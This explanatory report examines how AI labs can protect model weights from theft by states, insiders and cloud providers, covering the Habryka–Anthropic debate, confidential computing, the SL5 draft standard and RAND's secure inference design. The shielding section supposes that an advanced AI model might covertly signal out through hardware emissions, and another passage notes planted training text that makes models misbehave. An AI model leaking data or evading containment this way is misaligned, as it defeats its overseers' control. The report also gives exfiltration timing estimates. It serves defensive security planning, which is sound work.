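- In October 2026, Microsoft blamed a China-aligned group for an attack through ConnectWise, a software vendor. The group used AI agents to automate its work and reached more than 2,250 customer organizations at 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute, according to Kapko (2026), in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*. It misused the login credentials of applications in customers' Microsoft 365 accounts, as Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) describes.
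- In late 2025, a Russian group took over an administrator's account at an American organization and downloaded its entire cloud drive. It stayed for several months and found ways back in after the organization changed its passwords, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *Russian cyber-espionage group used stolen cloud data to hack into organizations*.
- Amazon attributed a five-year campaign to Russian military intelligence and said the attackers had used misconfigured routers and similar devices, not a weakness in AWS, as iDrop News' *Russia's GRU Target 'Low-Hanging Fruit' in 5-Year Cyberattack, Amazon Reports* relates.
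- Chinese-linked hackers have run AI inside cloud accounts they had broken into, at the victims' expense, according to Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds*.

None of these attackers needed to defeat anything like Nitro. A lab would face the same methods in its own building, so the attacks are weaker evidence against the hyperscalers than the 2023 theft is. However, much of the information about these cases came from cloud providers, which have an interest in who gets blamed.

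A clean record would be weak evidence, since successful state operations often stay secret. The board found that cloud providers do not always publish flaws in their own systems when customers don't have to do anything to fix them. Logs can also expire before anyone checks them. Microsoft dated the 2023 intrusion to mid-May partly from logs it kept for 30 days, so the group may have started earlier. If the State Department hadn't written its own detection alert, Microsoft's public record for that summer might also have looked clean.

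### The costs of sharing a cloud

Public clouds have a weakness that a single lab's data center does not, because many customers depend on the same management systems. AWS, like other providers, separates the servers that do customers' work from the "control plane", the systems that create, change and delete what customers rent. One failure in a shared system can expose otherwise unrelated organizations, as happened with the 2016 key. A lab's own control plane would probably have had less testing, but a flaw in it would expose only that lab, and an attacker couldn't open an account there to study it.

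Flaws can also let one customer reach another's data on the same server. In October 2026, a flaw in KVM, a widely used Linux hypervisor, let a virtual machine read its host's memory in the live service of Vercel, which runs code for its customers. *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that the researcher who exploited the flaw took full control of the host only in laboratory tests. Vercel rents bare-metal servers from Amazon and adds its own layer to keep customers apart, according to *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (Firerun, 2026). The case therefore shows the risk a customer takes on by replacing the provider's software with its own, as a lab would at its own site, rather than a failure of Amazon's Nitro.

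A month later, researchers used another KVM flaw to read 127 gigabytes of memory from a server at DigitalOcean, a smaller cloud provider, according to The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026). That much memory could hold about a quarter of a model with one trillion weights, stored at four bits each. This comparison somewhat overstates the danger because a running model's weights are mainly in the AI chips' own memory, though they often pass through the server's main memory when the model is loaded.

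Some flaws are in the processors themselves and affect anyone who uses them. In November 2026, Google Cloud warned that three flaws in an AMD processor could leak data between programs inside a virtual machine. Customers had to install patches and restart their machines to be safe, according to The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026). A lab that rents from a company with a large security team evidently still needs its own.

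Renting whole servers keeps other customers off the machines, but it is harder for a lab to avoid the shared login, storage and management systems. Services built on top of the servers add more places for mistakes. In March 2026, for example, researchers disclosed that a flaw in Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running AI models, exposed customers' data, according to The Hacker News.

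Serving customers also means storing more copies of the weights. Providers group their data centers into regions, and a model answers faster if it runs in a region near the user. Suppose a lab puts its weights in 20 regions, each with a 1 percent chance of a theft per year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 18 percent. In reality, the regions share software and management systems, so their risks are partly linked. That lowers the chance below 18 percent, but one flaw might expose the weights in many regions at once.

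Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes further risks for data centers abroad. A foreign government may have the legal power to make a company disclose data or change how it operates a site. Data centers far from home are also harder to defend. In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three AWS facilities in the Middle East. The damage and repairs after such a strike could make it easier to steal weights. A lab can reduce these risks by keeping its most valuable models out of such regions, but users there would get slower responses.

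### What can a lab buy?

Whether a cloud region counts as a "hardened environment" depends on the attacker. A large provider's ordinary commercial region protects well against criminals and snooping by other customers, probably better than most buildings a lab could open quickly. There is no public evidence that it would keep out a state determined to steal a particular model. RAND considered ordinary cloud hosting good enough only for the two lowest of its five security levels. A lab can rent more secure hosting, but the most secure kind isn't really available to rent.

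| What the lab rents | Extra protection from outsiders | What remains exposed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary commercial region | The provider's standard defenses | Servers and management systems shared with other customers |
| Whole servers, with or without a hypervisor | No other customer on the same server | Shared management systems; on bare metal, also the lab's own software |
| Dedicated campus | No other customers in the building | Any management systems that the campus shares with the rest of the cloud |
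| Government region | Separation from commercial regions, government certification and stricter rules for staff | Connections to the internet; gaps in the certification rules |
| Classified region | No connection to the public internet; staff with security clearances | Insiders and suppliers |

Certification of a provider's government regions shows only that the provider has met a list of requirements, and the list may be out of date. The board found that the US government's requirements did not consistently include sound security practices. It recommended updating FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for federal agencies, and allowing special reviews of a provider after a serious incident. In 2024, Microsoft moved its signing keys into secure hardware in both its public and US government clouds, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report*.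 This suggests that the government clouds did not fully have that protection before.

Classified regions, which Amazon and Microsoft operate for American defense and intelligence agencies, have the strongest claim to being secure. But they exist for government work, so a lab can't simply rent one to train its next commercial model. They are also disconnected from the internet, so a lab couldn't use them to serve the public. Outsiders know very little about how well these regions have resisted attack, since the agencies that use them would be unlikely to announce a theft.

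For a commercial lab, the best available option is probably a dedicated campus run by a hyperscaler, with as few links to the shared cloud as the provider will agree to. The lab can ask for a separate login system and hold its own encryption keys, and it should ask for complete logs. The Cyber Safety Review Board wanted providers to record every access to customers' business data, including their own, and to keep the logs for at least six months and make them available at no extra charge. The State Department detected the Storm-0558 intrusion using logs it had paid extra for and an alert it had written itself, so a lab that rents its data centers also needs people who can write alerts and monitor its logs.

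## Could a cloud provider take the weights itself?

A lab that rents from Amazon, Google or Microsoft relies on them to keep thieves out. But these companies also develop AI models, and Google competes with Anthropic and OpenAI for the same customers. The lab is giving copies of its most valuable product to companies that could use it themselves. In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that a cloud provider could copy Claude's weights if its leaders wanted to. Two Anthropic employees replied publicly.

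Habryka had commercial rivals in mind, but his argument also matters for state attackers, because a state that recruits the right person at a cloud company gains some of the access the company has.

### Habryka's argument

Habryka assumed that a lab's weights are no more secure than the companies that host them. This is hard to dispute unless hardware can reliably hide the weights from the people who run the machines.

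Habryka then argued that copies of Claude's weights sit in many ordinary commercial data centers, without the extra precautions of government clouds. He inferred this because customers could use Claude in a wide range of Amazon and Google cloud regions, and Microsoft had just announced that it would offer Claude too. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed Claude Opus 4.6, its best model at the time, as available through all three companies' cloud services. The only model it listed on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds was Claude Gov, a version for national security work. This fits Habryka's inference but doesn't prove it, because a cloud company can sell access to a model that runs on somebody else's machines. The list also doesn't show how well anyone protects those machines.

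Habryka's next premise was that if a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a corporate espionage team to get the weights, the team would have "virtually unlimited physical access" to the machines. He thought it quite unlikely that Anthropic had cameras in these buildings, or entry logs that the provider couldn't alter. Even with both, Anthropic would struggle to confirm that the cameras covered the right machines. Unlike a technician acting alone, a team with an executive's backing doesn't have to deceive its employer and can change the records that would expose it.

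Finally, Habryka argued that current servers can't withstand such a team, because protecting a machine from someone who has physical possession of it is extremely difficult. He cited a paper in which Anthropic described how data centers could make this kind of theft much harder. Most of the measures were not standard practice, and he took the paper as a sign that Anthropic's own hosts didn't fully comply with them. That inference is weaker than his point about hardware, since a company can recommend measures that its suppliers have already adopted.

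Habryka concluded that Anthropic was probably violating its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which describes how it will manage catastrophic risks. In it, Anthropic had promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams, and Habryka saw no exception for teams at the companies that host Claude. He mainly wanted to know whether the policy meant anything, and didn't consider the hosting especially reckless.

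Habryka also guessed, without data, that there was a 50 percent chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of such a theft, and about a 6 percent chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year. That year has now ended without a known theft, but this is only weak evidence that 6 percent was too high, because a theft was unlikely even at 6 percent and a successful one might never become public.

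In a postscript, he guessed that many attackers without state-level skills could now get the weights from Microsoft, whose data centers he understood to be less secure than Google's or Amazon's. He stressed that he was really not confident of this. The 2023 email theft only weakly supports his guess, since that theft involved login systems.

### The replies

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company used the same protections everywhere it deployed its models, and that "cloud environments are no different". Anthropic had made no exceptions for the partners Habryka named. Clinton added that he couldn't discuss specific partnerships.

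Habryka then asked whether Google, Microsoft and Amazon would be unable to extract the weights even if their executives supported the attempt. He accepted that, if so, Anthropic would be keeping its promise. By Habryka's account, Clinton replied briefly that a May 2025 policy change had dealt with the concern by excluding "sophisticated insiders". Clinton therefore never publicly claimed that a cloud provider hosting the weights would be unable to take them. His silence on the details is weak evidence either way, because describing the defenses in detail could help attackers.

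Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, replied that this kind of theft was outside the policy's scope and that he thought it was unlikely. He doubted that the cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners, and he didn't expect executives to approve such a theft, at least until AI was far more capable. At the time, he worried mainly about individuals and small groups of terrorists who might misuse a stolen model. Security that stopped most opportunistic thieves would contain that danger, and a copy held by Amazon or Google would add little to it.

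Other critics pointed to the consequences of getting caught. The theft would almost certainly be a felony, so executives could go to prison and prosecutors could charge the company itself. Cloud companies depend on their customers' trust, and a provider that had stolen from one customer would have trouble keeping the others. Amazon and Google would also be harming a company they have invested in.

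Habryka answered that executives sometimes commit crimes under pressure. He gave the example of Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests even though he thought it had much less to gain than a cloud company would from a leading AI model. He imagined a case where 30 percent of Microsoft's share price depended on having the best model, stealing the weights made Microsoft 10 percent more likely to have it, and the chance of getting caught was below 10 percent.

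If the theft raised the chance of having the best model by ten percentage points, the expected gain would be 3 percent of Microsoft's value. At a 10 percent chance of getting caught, the theft would be profitable on average only if exposure cost the company less than 30 percent of its value. A cloud provider might well lose more than that, and the calculation leaves out the risk of prison. But at a 2 percent chance, the theft would be profitable on average even if exposure destroyed the company. Deterrence therefore depends heavily on whether a lab could detect a theft by its cloud provider, which owns most of the logs and cameras.

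The critics seem right that executives were unlikely to order a theft in 2025. That is less reassuring for a model that can automate AI research, because such a model would be worth far more to a rival. Karnofsky allowed for this by limiting his reassurance to AI systems about as capable as those of the time.

### Who counts as an insider?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, which took effect on May 14, 2025, describes a set of protections called ASL-3. These are for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, and the name has no direct connection to RAND's SL3. The policy lists the attackers who should find it very hard to steal such a model: activist hackers, criminals, terrorist organizations, corporate espionage teams, Anthropic's own employees, and states using broad methods that don't target a particular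 company.

Anthropic's security commitment excluded states that specifically target the company, for instance by recruiting an insider. It also excluded about ten other groups with state-level resources. So Anthropic had not promised to withstand a foreign intelligence service that recruited a cloud technician to steal Claude, and Habryka didn't argue that it had. He and Karnofsky disagreed about people at cloud companies who had no state backing.

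In a footnote, Anthropic said it would protect the weights from "basic" insiders, who have no access to the systems that process the weights. It did not promise protection from "sophisticated" insiders, who have such access or can request it for a limited time. Before the May 2025 change, it had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to its list of updates (Anthropic, 2026).

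The promise covers different people depending on what "insider" means:

| Person | If insiders are only Anthropic's staff | If insiders are people authorized to access the weights | If insiders are all people who can reach the machines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic engineer with access to the weights | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Cloud employee authorized to access the weights | Covered | Excluded | Excluded |
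| Cloud technician or executive who can reach the machines but has no authority over the weights | Covered | Covered | Excluded |

Habryka believed "insiders" meant Anthropic's staff and, at most, its contractors. At first, he thought Karnofsky meant everyone who could reach the machines. He estimated that this would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he and others who had read the policy had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky replied that fewer people would be excluded outside Anthropic than inside it, and that he didn't think thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access to the weights. The two men were counting different groups, and no published headcounts were available to either of them.

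The wording favors Habryka's reading. Anthropic attached the footnote to the words "internal employees", and when it explained the change, it referred to the "relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft". Anthropic also required itself to document how its models would meet the standard in a partner's environment. That requirement would be much weaker if it excluded everyone who worked in the partner's building.

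Karnofsky cited guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA that seemed closer to his reading. His reading also has some practical logic, because people with authorized access are hard to guard against no matter who employs them, and a company already has reasons to keep that group small and vet its members. RAND's report on model weights doesn't settle the matter. In one passage, it gives company employees as an example of insider threats, which suggests there are other kinds, but almost everywhere else it mentions only employees.

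Karnofsky later said he had been thinking of people with authorized access to the weights, and he didn't know why the footnote referred to access to systems instead. He thought the promise did cover cloud employees who could touch the machines but weren't authorized to access the weights. His impression was that Anthropic was well protected against them, though he didn't know all the details of how the company had vetted its partners' security.

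So the two men disagreed less than it first appeared. Both thought Anthropic had promised to protect the weights from an unauthorized cloud technician, but Habryka doubted it could keep that promise if an executive supported the technician.

### What Anthropic promises now

Karnofsky said he would push for a clearer policy. Anthropic rewrote the whole document in February 2026, but its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, doesn't define "insider" or set a rule for cloud hosts. The requirement to document how models meet the standard in a partner's environment is also gone.

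Instead, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. In the February risk report, it said these protections again cover corporate espionage but exclude sophisticated insiders. It also kept the definition that Karnofsky couldn't explain, which is based on access to systems that process the weights, so a cloud technician's status remains unclear. Anthropic wrote that defending against the attackers it excluded would take security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved".

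The risk report includes ten notable security measures. Among them, Anthropic limits how fast data can leave sensitive networks, requires a second employee to approve access to the weights, and makes people with privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour. These measures are more useful against outside hackers and dishonest employees than against the cloud provider. Anthropic uses the cloud platforms' own tools to stop anyone from storing weights outside approved locations, so it relies on the provider to enforce that rule. A limit on network traffic also would not stop someone from carrying equipment out of the building.

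Anthropic recommends stronger security for AI that can automate the work of a whole research staff. It says developers should reach roughly RAND's SL4, and that even insiders with the greatest possible access, including the chief executive, should gain little ability to cause a catastrophe. But Anthropic says these are recommendations for the industry, and that it can't commit to following them alone. It also suggests that developers under a credible safety regime would not have to treat each other as threats to their weights. If Google were under such a regime, Anthropic could follow the recommendations without protecting Claude's weights from Google.

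For now, the most important terms are probably in Anthropic's contracts with its hosts. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, a senior staff member, must review major contracts for consistency with the policy, including those for deploying models through partners. The public can't see whether the hosting contracts give Anthropic its own cameras, reliable entry logs or the right to inspect the servers.

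### How Amazon locks out its own staff

Amazon's Nitro system is the best-documented reason to doubt that a cloud technician could take the weights. On a conventional server, an administrator can usually log in to the hypervisor and read customers' data in memory. Nitro's hypervisor has no login, and Amazon provides no master account that bypasses this, even for maintenance.

The features that protect Nitro servers from outsiders also hinder a technician. If a technician alters the startup software, the server goes out of service, and a stolen drive contains only encrypted data. A technician may be able to send properly authenticated commands over the management network, but Amazon says none of them gives access to customers' data.

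Senior employees face the same limits when they use the normal management systems. But Amazon writes and approves the software that enforces those limits, and it can update that software while servers are running. An executive could try to get engineers to write a version that copies customers' data. This would probably involve several people and leave records, so it would be much harder than bribing one technician. Still, a lab has to trust Amazon's internal checks to prevent it.

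NCC Group's 2023 review of Nitro's design found no indication that an Amazon employee could access customers' data on any server. That is good evidence that Amazon did not leave its staff an official way in, but the design review did not test what a well-equipped team could do with an opened server.

One critic used Nitro to argue that Habryka had confused being near a machine with having access to its data. This is a good answer to the idea that a data center manager could walk up to a server and copy the weights. Habryka replied that hardware security has a long history of failing against people with unlimited access to the machine. He guessed that a mildly sophisticated team could get the weights from a typical rack running Claude.

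Google and Microsoft use different systems from Nitro, so a lab would need separate evidence about each. The same critic went too far in treating Nitro as typical of any competent cloud provider. Microsoft's handling of its login keys before 2023 is a reason not to assume all large providers are equally careful.

Another critic objected that Habryka had not examined the providers' other safeguards. A company can compensate for imperfect hardware by screening its staff, controlling who enters the building and recording what they do. The providers already protect classified government data, so they know how to guard against insiders. Habryka answered that Claude appeared to run mostly in ordinary data centers, without the precautions used in classified ones. A provider's own safeguards are also much less effective against its leaders than against a rogue employee.

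### Hiding the weights from the host

A lab could rely less on the host's good behavior if the hardware kept the weights secret. Confidential computing is designed to do this by having the processor keep a program's data encrypted in memory, so that even the machine's administrator can't read it. Anthropic's paper applies the idea to inference, which means running a trained model.

The lab needs to know that a remote machine really has these protections before it sends the key to the weights. It can find out through a process called remote attestation:

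1. The chipmaker puts a secret signing key inside each processor and publishes the information that others need to check its signatures.
2. The host starts the lab's program in a protected part of the processor. The processor calculates a "fingerprint" of the program, a short number that changes if anyone alters even one character of the code.
3. The lab sends the processor a random number. The processor signs a statement that contains this number and the program's fingerprint.
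4. The lab checks that the signature belongs to a genuine processor, that the fingerprint matches the program it approved, and that the random number is the one it just sent. The last check stops the host from reusing an old statement.
5. If everything matches, the lab sends the key in a form that only the protected program can read. The program then decrypts the weights inside the protected area.

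If a cloud administrator edits the program to save a copy of the weights, the program's fingerprint changes and the lab withholds the key. The administrator can still switch off the machine or delete the encrypted file, but neither gives a rival the model.

This is harder with large AI models because their weights are spread across several processors. A two-terabyte model spread over ten AI chips needs protection in all ten and on the connections between them. If the main processor supports confidential computing but the AI chips don't, the weights lose their protection when they reach the AI chips, which do most of the computation. The draft SL5 Standard therefore calls for security features in the AI chips themselves.

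Attestation also requires the lab to trust the chipmaker, because anyone who could copy the secret signing keys could make false statements look genuine. The approved program must also be free of serious flaws, since a hacker who takes it over can read whatever it reads. Attestation ordinarily identifies the chip and the code but not where the chip is, so it would not usually resolve Habryka's worry that a host could mislead a lab about the location of its machines.

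Research published in 2025 showed why it matters that vendors commonly make no promises about physical attacks.

Confidential computing can therefore protect the weights well from an administrator working remotely, but much less well from a team with physical access to the machine and plenty of time. Guards and cameras normally make up for some of that weakness, but in Habryka's scenario the guards work for the company that wants the weights.

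Habryka's claim that hardware alone wouldn't stop a determined host is convincing on the public evidence. Whether an ordinary cloud employee could take the weights without help is much less clear, at least at Amazon. Because Clinton declined to discuss Anthropic's partners, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic has arranged stronger protections than other customers get.

### What a lab-run site changes

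If a lab moves its servers out of a rival hyperscaler's data center, the rival's executives can no longer order a team into the server hall. This protects a model only until the lab sends a copy to a rival's data center. If its contract with the landlord allows, the lab can also choose the cameras and keep the entry logs, which gives it a better chance of noticing a theft.

Even in a lab's own data center, a competitor may have made the chips. If Anthropic wanted the TPUs at its Louisiana campus to prove which code they were running, it would have to rely at least partly on Google's design. But Google would have far less opportunity to take the weights by designing the chips than by running the data center.

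The lab-run site still has technicians, many of them employed by landlords and operators. These companies don't compete with Anthropic in developing AI models, so their leaders have less reason to want the weights. That matters little against a state attacker, because an intelligence service can recruit a technician regardless of what the employer wants, and it needs only one person with the right access.

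A technician at the new site might even face fewer technical barriers. A lab that leaves Amazon's cloud loses Nitro, so it needs another way to stop the people who maintain its servers from reading the data on them. Confidential computing would still help, but it would be just as vulnerable to physical attack.

Anthropic seems aware of the problem. In October 2026, Anthropic (2026) added goals for data center physical security and platform security to its public safety roadmap, explaining that both mattered more as it built its own data centers and used more bare-metal servers. It had also built a prototype of how its work would look under extreme security practices, but had not focused on equally strong physical security. The new goals are part of a wider set of improvements due by July 2027, when some of Anthropic's own sites will already be running.

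## What protections does control of the building make possible?

The most detailed public description of a data center that might withstand a top-priority state operation is the draft SL5 Standard, which Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026. They want labs to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 security within six months of deciding they need it. The draft is only version 0.1, and it concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as construction and chip design. It is written as additions to a catalog of security controls from NIST, the US standards agency, and a lab would also need most of the ordinary measures that high-security organizations already use.

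### An isolated network with enclaves inside it

The design starts with an air gap, meaning the network where the lab trains its models and uses them internally has no connection to any outside network, including the internet. A hacker abroad who steals a password still can't reach the network without first getting a person, a device or tampered equipment inside.

The isolated network can cover several buildings. Researchers could use it from an office in San Francisco, for example, if the office met the same physical standards as the data center. All traffic between buildings passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so if a state has found a flaw in one, the other still protects the data.

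This network contains the weight enclaves, the only places where the lab may use protected weights. Training and inference happen there. Other work, including experiments that AI models design and run themselves, happens elsewhere on the isolated network. An enclave runs only code that the lab has tested and cryptographically signed, and nobody can open an interactive session there. These restrictions make it much harder for a dishonest engineer, or a hacker using an engineer's account, to run a few lines of code that copy the weights. They would also slow down honest engineers, who often find mistakes by typing commands and looking at the results.

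Incoming data can also be dangerous because an attacker may have planted text that makes a model misbehave after training on it. The lab therefore holds outside data in a separate staging area until automated filters have checked it, and people review what the filters flag. Thiergart and colleagues concede that even the best current filters are not good enough to stop a sophisticated attacker.

### Walls, doors and people

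The physical rules come from the US government's standards for rooms where officials handle secret intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier with soundproofing and, where safety codes allow, no windows. The rules ban wireless devices, microphones and video-conferencing cameras inside. People enter through a vestibule with two interlocking doors, which stops an intruder from following an employee in.

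Metal shielding around the rooms and special equipment on the power supply keep eavesdroppers from picking up the signals that computers give off. Inside the weight enclaves, each rack of servers also has its own shielded cabinet, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels, or cut their power by a factor of ten billion. One reason for this second layer is that an advanced AI model might learn to send messages out of the building by varying its own hardware's emissions.

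Only people with the highest of five internal clearance levels may enter these rooms without an escort, and only in pairs. Someone with that clearance must accompany every vendor and log everything the vendor does. A state that has recruited one technician must therefore recruit or deceive another. The rule is expensive because filling one position around the clock takes 4.2 employees working 40 hours a week. A site that needed 20 pairs on duty at all times would need at least 168 people with the top clearance.

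### Chips that shut out the server

In an ordinary AI server, a main processor called the host controls the AI chips, or accelerators, and can often read their memory. An attacker who takes over the host may therefore be able to copy the weights. The SL5 draft calls for accelerators that control access to their own memory, so that even an administrator of the host can't read it. Data would arrive encrypted, and the accelerator would encrypt any data it sends out. The accelerators would also run only signed code and detect physical tampering.

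Signed code is not enough if an attacker can combine approved operations in a harmful way. For example, one operation might copy a block of memory and another might send results to the host, and together they could export the weights. Thiergart and colleagues suggest using chips that accept operations only in an approved order, or combining operations into larger bundles that the lab has verified as a whole.

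Current chips don't fully meet these requirements. For instance, memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on security features in the host's processor. Controlling the building can't fix this, because chipmakers have to include the features before they finish a chip's design. Buyers also have limited leverage because so few companies make this hardware, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026). But a lab that owns its chips can test a sample before accepting delivery, and a lab that controls the server hall can keep people from tampering with the chips later.

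### Why construction comes first

Thiergart and colleagues started with construction and procurement because a lab can't add these protections quickly once it needs them. A room's shielding has to be continuous, and every cable, pipe and air duct that crosses it needs special treatment. Adding shielding around a hall of running servers would probably mean shutting down much of the hall.

The strongest security argument for a lab to shape a site from the start is that it may be stuck with a badly designed hall for the whole of a 20-year lease, whereas engineers can often fix a software flaw within days. Anthropic sometimes commits to a building years before it chooses the chips, which gives it time to influence the design. It doesn't have that opportunity with an existing site like Colossus 1.

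Some of the work may be easier to do later than the draft implies. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from a three-week study, describes metal enclosures, filters and jammers that could be added to an existing data center. The parts would cost less than 1 percent of the price of the computers. A few kilobits per second might still leak out with these defenses in place. At five kilobits per second, a two-terabyte model would take about a century to leak out.

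However, MIRI designed this for inspectors who check whether a country is obeying an AI treaty. Catching a country cheating once is enough for those inspectors, but a spy who has stolen a model still has it after getting caught. The leak rate it tolerates is also enough to transmit a typical 256-bit encryption key in about a twentieth of a second. Retrofitted shielding might therefore keep the weights from leaking directly, but it is less convincing as protection for the keys.

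### A limit on outgoing data

The SL5 draft also calls for a physical limit on how fast data can leave a weight enclave. A hardware device on the outgoing line caps the speed, regardless of the software on either side. The cap still works if an attacker has got past every other digital defense undetected.

A two-terabyte model is 16 trillion bits. The table shows how long a thief would need to send out the full model, or the half-terabyte version with rounded weights, at three illustrative speeds.

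| Speed limit | Full model, 2 terabytes | Rounded model, 0.5 terabytes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days | 11 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days |

These times assume the thief uses the whole line. If the thief could use only 1 percent of it without setting off an alarm, sending the full model at the lowest speed would take about 50 years. But a thief might compress the weights further, as the title of *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) suggests, so the lab should set the limit well below the speed that looks safe for the full file.

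The limit must also be high enough to carry the model's answers. If a model produces 50 tokens (words or parts of words) per second and each token takes 32 bits, one answer uses 1,600 bits per second, and a line of one megabit per second can carry about 600 answers at once. That may be enough for a model that only the lab's researchers use. A million simultaneous users would need 1.6 gigabits per second, and at that speed an attacker could copy out the whole model in less than three hours.

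Labs can reduce this conflict by sending less data out. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes that text compresses much better than weights do, so a lab that compresses its answers can set a tighter limit on outgoing data. It also describes a layered system in which a weaker model sends questions to the most capable model, receives only short answers, and then writes the full reply.

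A lab can limit outgoing data without having its own building. Anthropic was already doing this in 2025, when it relied on rented data centers, as *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes. But the limit is only useful if data has no other way out. In a cloud data center, the provider runs the network and has its own management connections to the servers, and the lab has to trust the provider's account of where those connections lead. A lab that controls the building can trace every cable itself, though it still has to search people for storage devices.

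### The cost of keeping each enclave in one building

Each weight enclave has to fit within a single facility, and no network may directly connect two enclaves. If a lab needs to move more data between them than the outgoing limit allows, it has to send encrypted drives by road or air. These rules protect the weights from anyone who taps a long-distance line, but they make it very difficult to train one model at several sites.

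When several sites train a model together, each usually trains its own copy on different data. After every step, the sites combine their changes to keep the copies identical. For a trillion-weight model, one set of changes could be about as large as the model itself. At one megabit per second, a site would need half a year to send the changes from a single step.

A method called DiLoCo reduces the traffic by letting each site take many steps on its own before the sites average their changes. By late 2025, related experiments had cut communication by a factor of up to 500 for models of up to ten billion weights, according to *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025). If each step takes ten seconds and the sites exchange two terabytes every 500 steps, each site still needs about 3.2 gigabits per second, which is 3,200 times the illustrative limit. An attacker could use a connection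 that fast to steal the model in 83 minutes.

Thiergart and colleagues describe as speculative the idea that sites could send the changes on drives once a day, at least during the later stage of training, when a model practices tasks and learns from the results. If each step took ten seconds, the sites would work separately for 8,640 steps between deliveries, and *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) found that communicating less already makes it harder to combine the sites' work well. Thiergart and colleagues also leave open whether long-distance lines could be made secure enough, which might allow a looser rule.

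Under the current draft, a lab would want one very large site for its most sensitive training. Anthropic's leases are spread over several states, and its Kentucky and Louisiana campuses have well under a gigawatt each. A lab that signs many medium-sized leases gets capacity quickly, but it may have no single site big enough to train its best model in an enclave.

### RAND's data center for running models

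RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a more limited site that protects a trained model while people use it. RAND presented the design in August 2026 as an SL5 facility that companies could start building with proven technology.

The design splits the system into strictly separate partitions and uses data diodes, links that can physically carry data in only one direction. A simple diode is an optical fiber with a light source at one end and only a light sensor at the other. Nothing can leave through a diode that carries questions in, so answers need a separate outgoing link. That link could also carry stolen weights, so security depends heavily on the rules for what may pass between partitions.

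For this reason, RAND wants formal verification of the most critical parts. Engineers write exactly what a component should do, then prove mathematically that its design does this for every possible input. Ordinary testing covers only the inputs somebody thought to try. A proof can't help if the engineers wrote the wrong rule, or if a supplier delivers hardware that differs from the design.

These protections make the site less convenient to use. It has limited connections and fixed software, and very few people may enter. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a RAND presentation from March 2026, describes similar choices. Comer and Young (2026) listed the steps that a data center has to perform and removed every unnecessary feature. The resulting custom system works intermittently, and its users have to tolerate delays. They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data center has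 "limited upside". A lab that updates its software every week and serves millions of customers could hardly work this way. RAND recommends its design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

RAND's optimism is compatible with Nevo's view that no existing site could both defend the most advanced AI and make full use of it. RAND's design gives up much of that use, and Nevo had himself proposed small pilots for inference as a first step. He thought they could also serve as emergency shelters for models found to be dangerous only after training. By then, the lab would have trained and tested the model somewhere less secure, so moving it into a shelter would help only if nobody had already stolen a copy and the lab deleted every copy outside the shelter.

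### Could a contract secure the same protections?

The SL5 draft does not require a lab to own its building. Anthropic's leased sites also depend on contracts, so the useful comparison is between a contract with a landlord and operator, and a contract with a hyperscaler that builds a dedicated campus to the lab's specifications.

Relying on a cloud provider has a good precedent. The *SL5 Control Catalog* explains that the US Defense Department has a standard, IL6, for cloud providers that handle secret information. The full SL5 Standard will build on IL6. But a lab can't enforce its rules as strongly as the US government, which can investigate a contractor's staff and withdraw their clearances.

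| Protection | What a contract can secure | What remains difficult |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shielding and vestibules | Detailed specifications, with tests before the lab moves in | Hidden changes during or after construction |
| Air gap and outgoing limit | A separate network and hardware that the lab supplies | Proving that the operator has no other connection |
| Signed code and secure chips | The right to control software and test samples | Features that the chipmaker doesn't offer |
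| Inspection | Unannounced visits to any part of the site | Permission to take apart the provider's own equipment |
| Staffing | The lab's approval of everyone who enters the server hall | Warning signs known only to the employer |
| Access logs | Live copies, or the lab's own cameras and door readers | Entrances and equipment that the logs don't cover |

The first two protections are easier to arrange before construction than afterward, whoever builds the site. During construction, the lab can send its own engineers to watch workers build the walls and install the cables. Once the site is running, the lab has to rely much more on inspection, staffing and logs.

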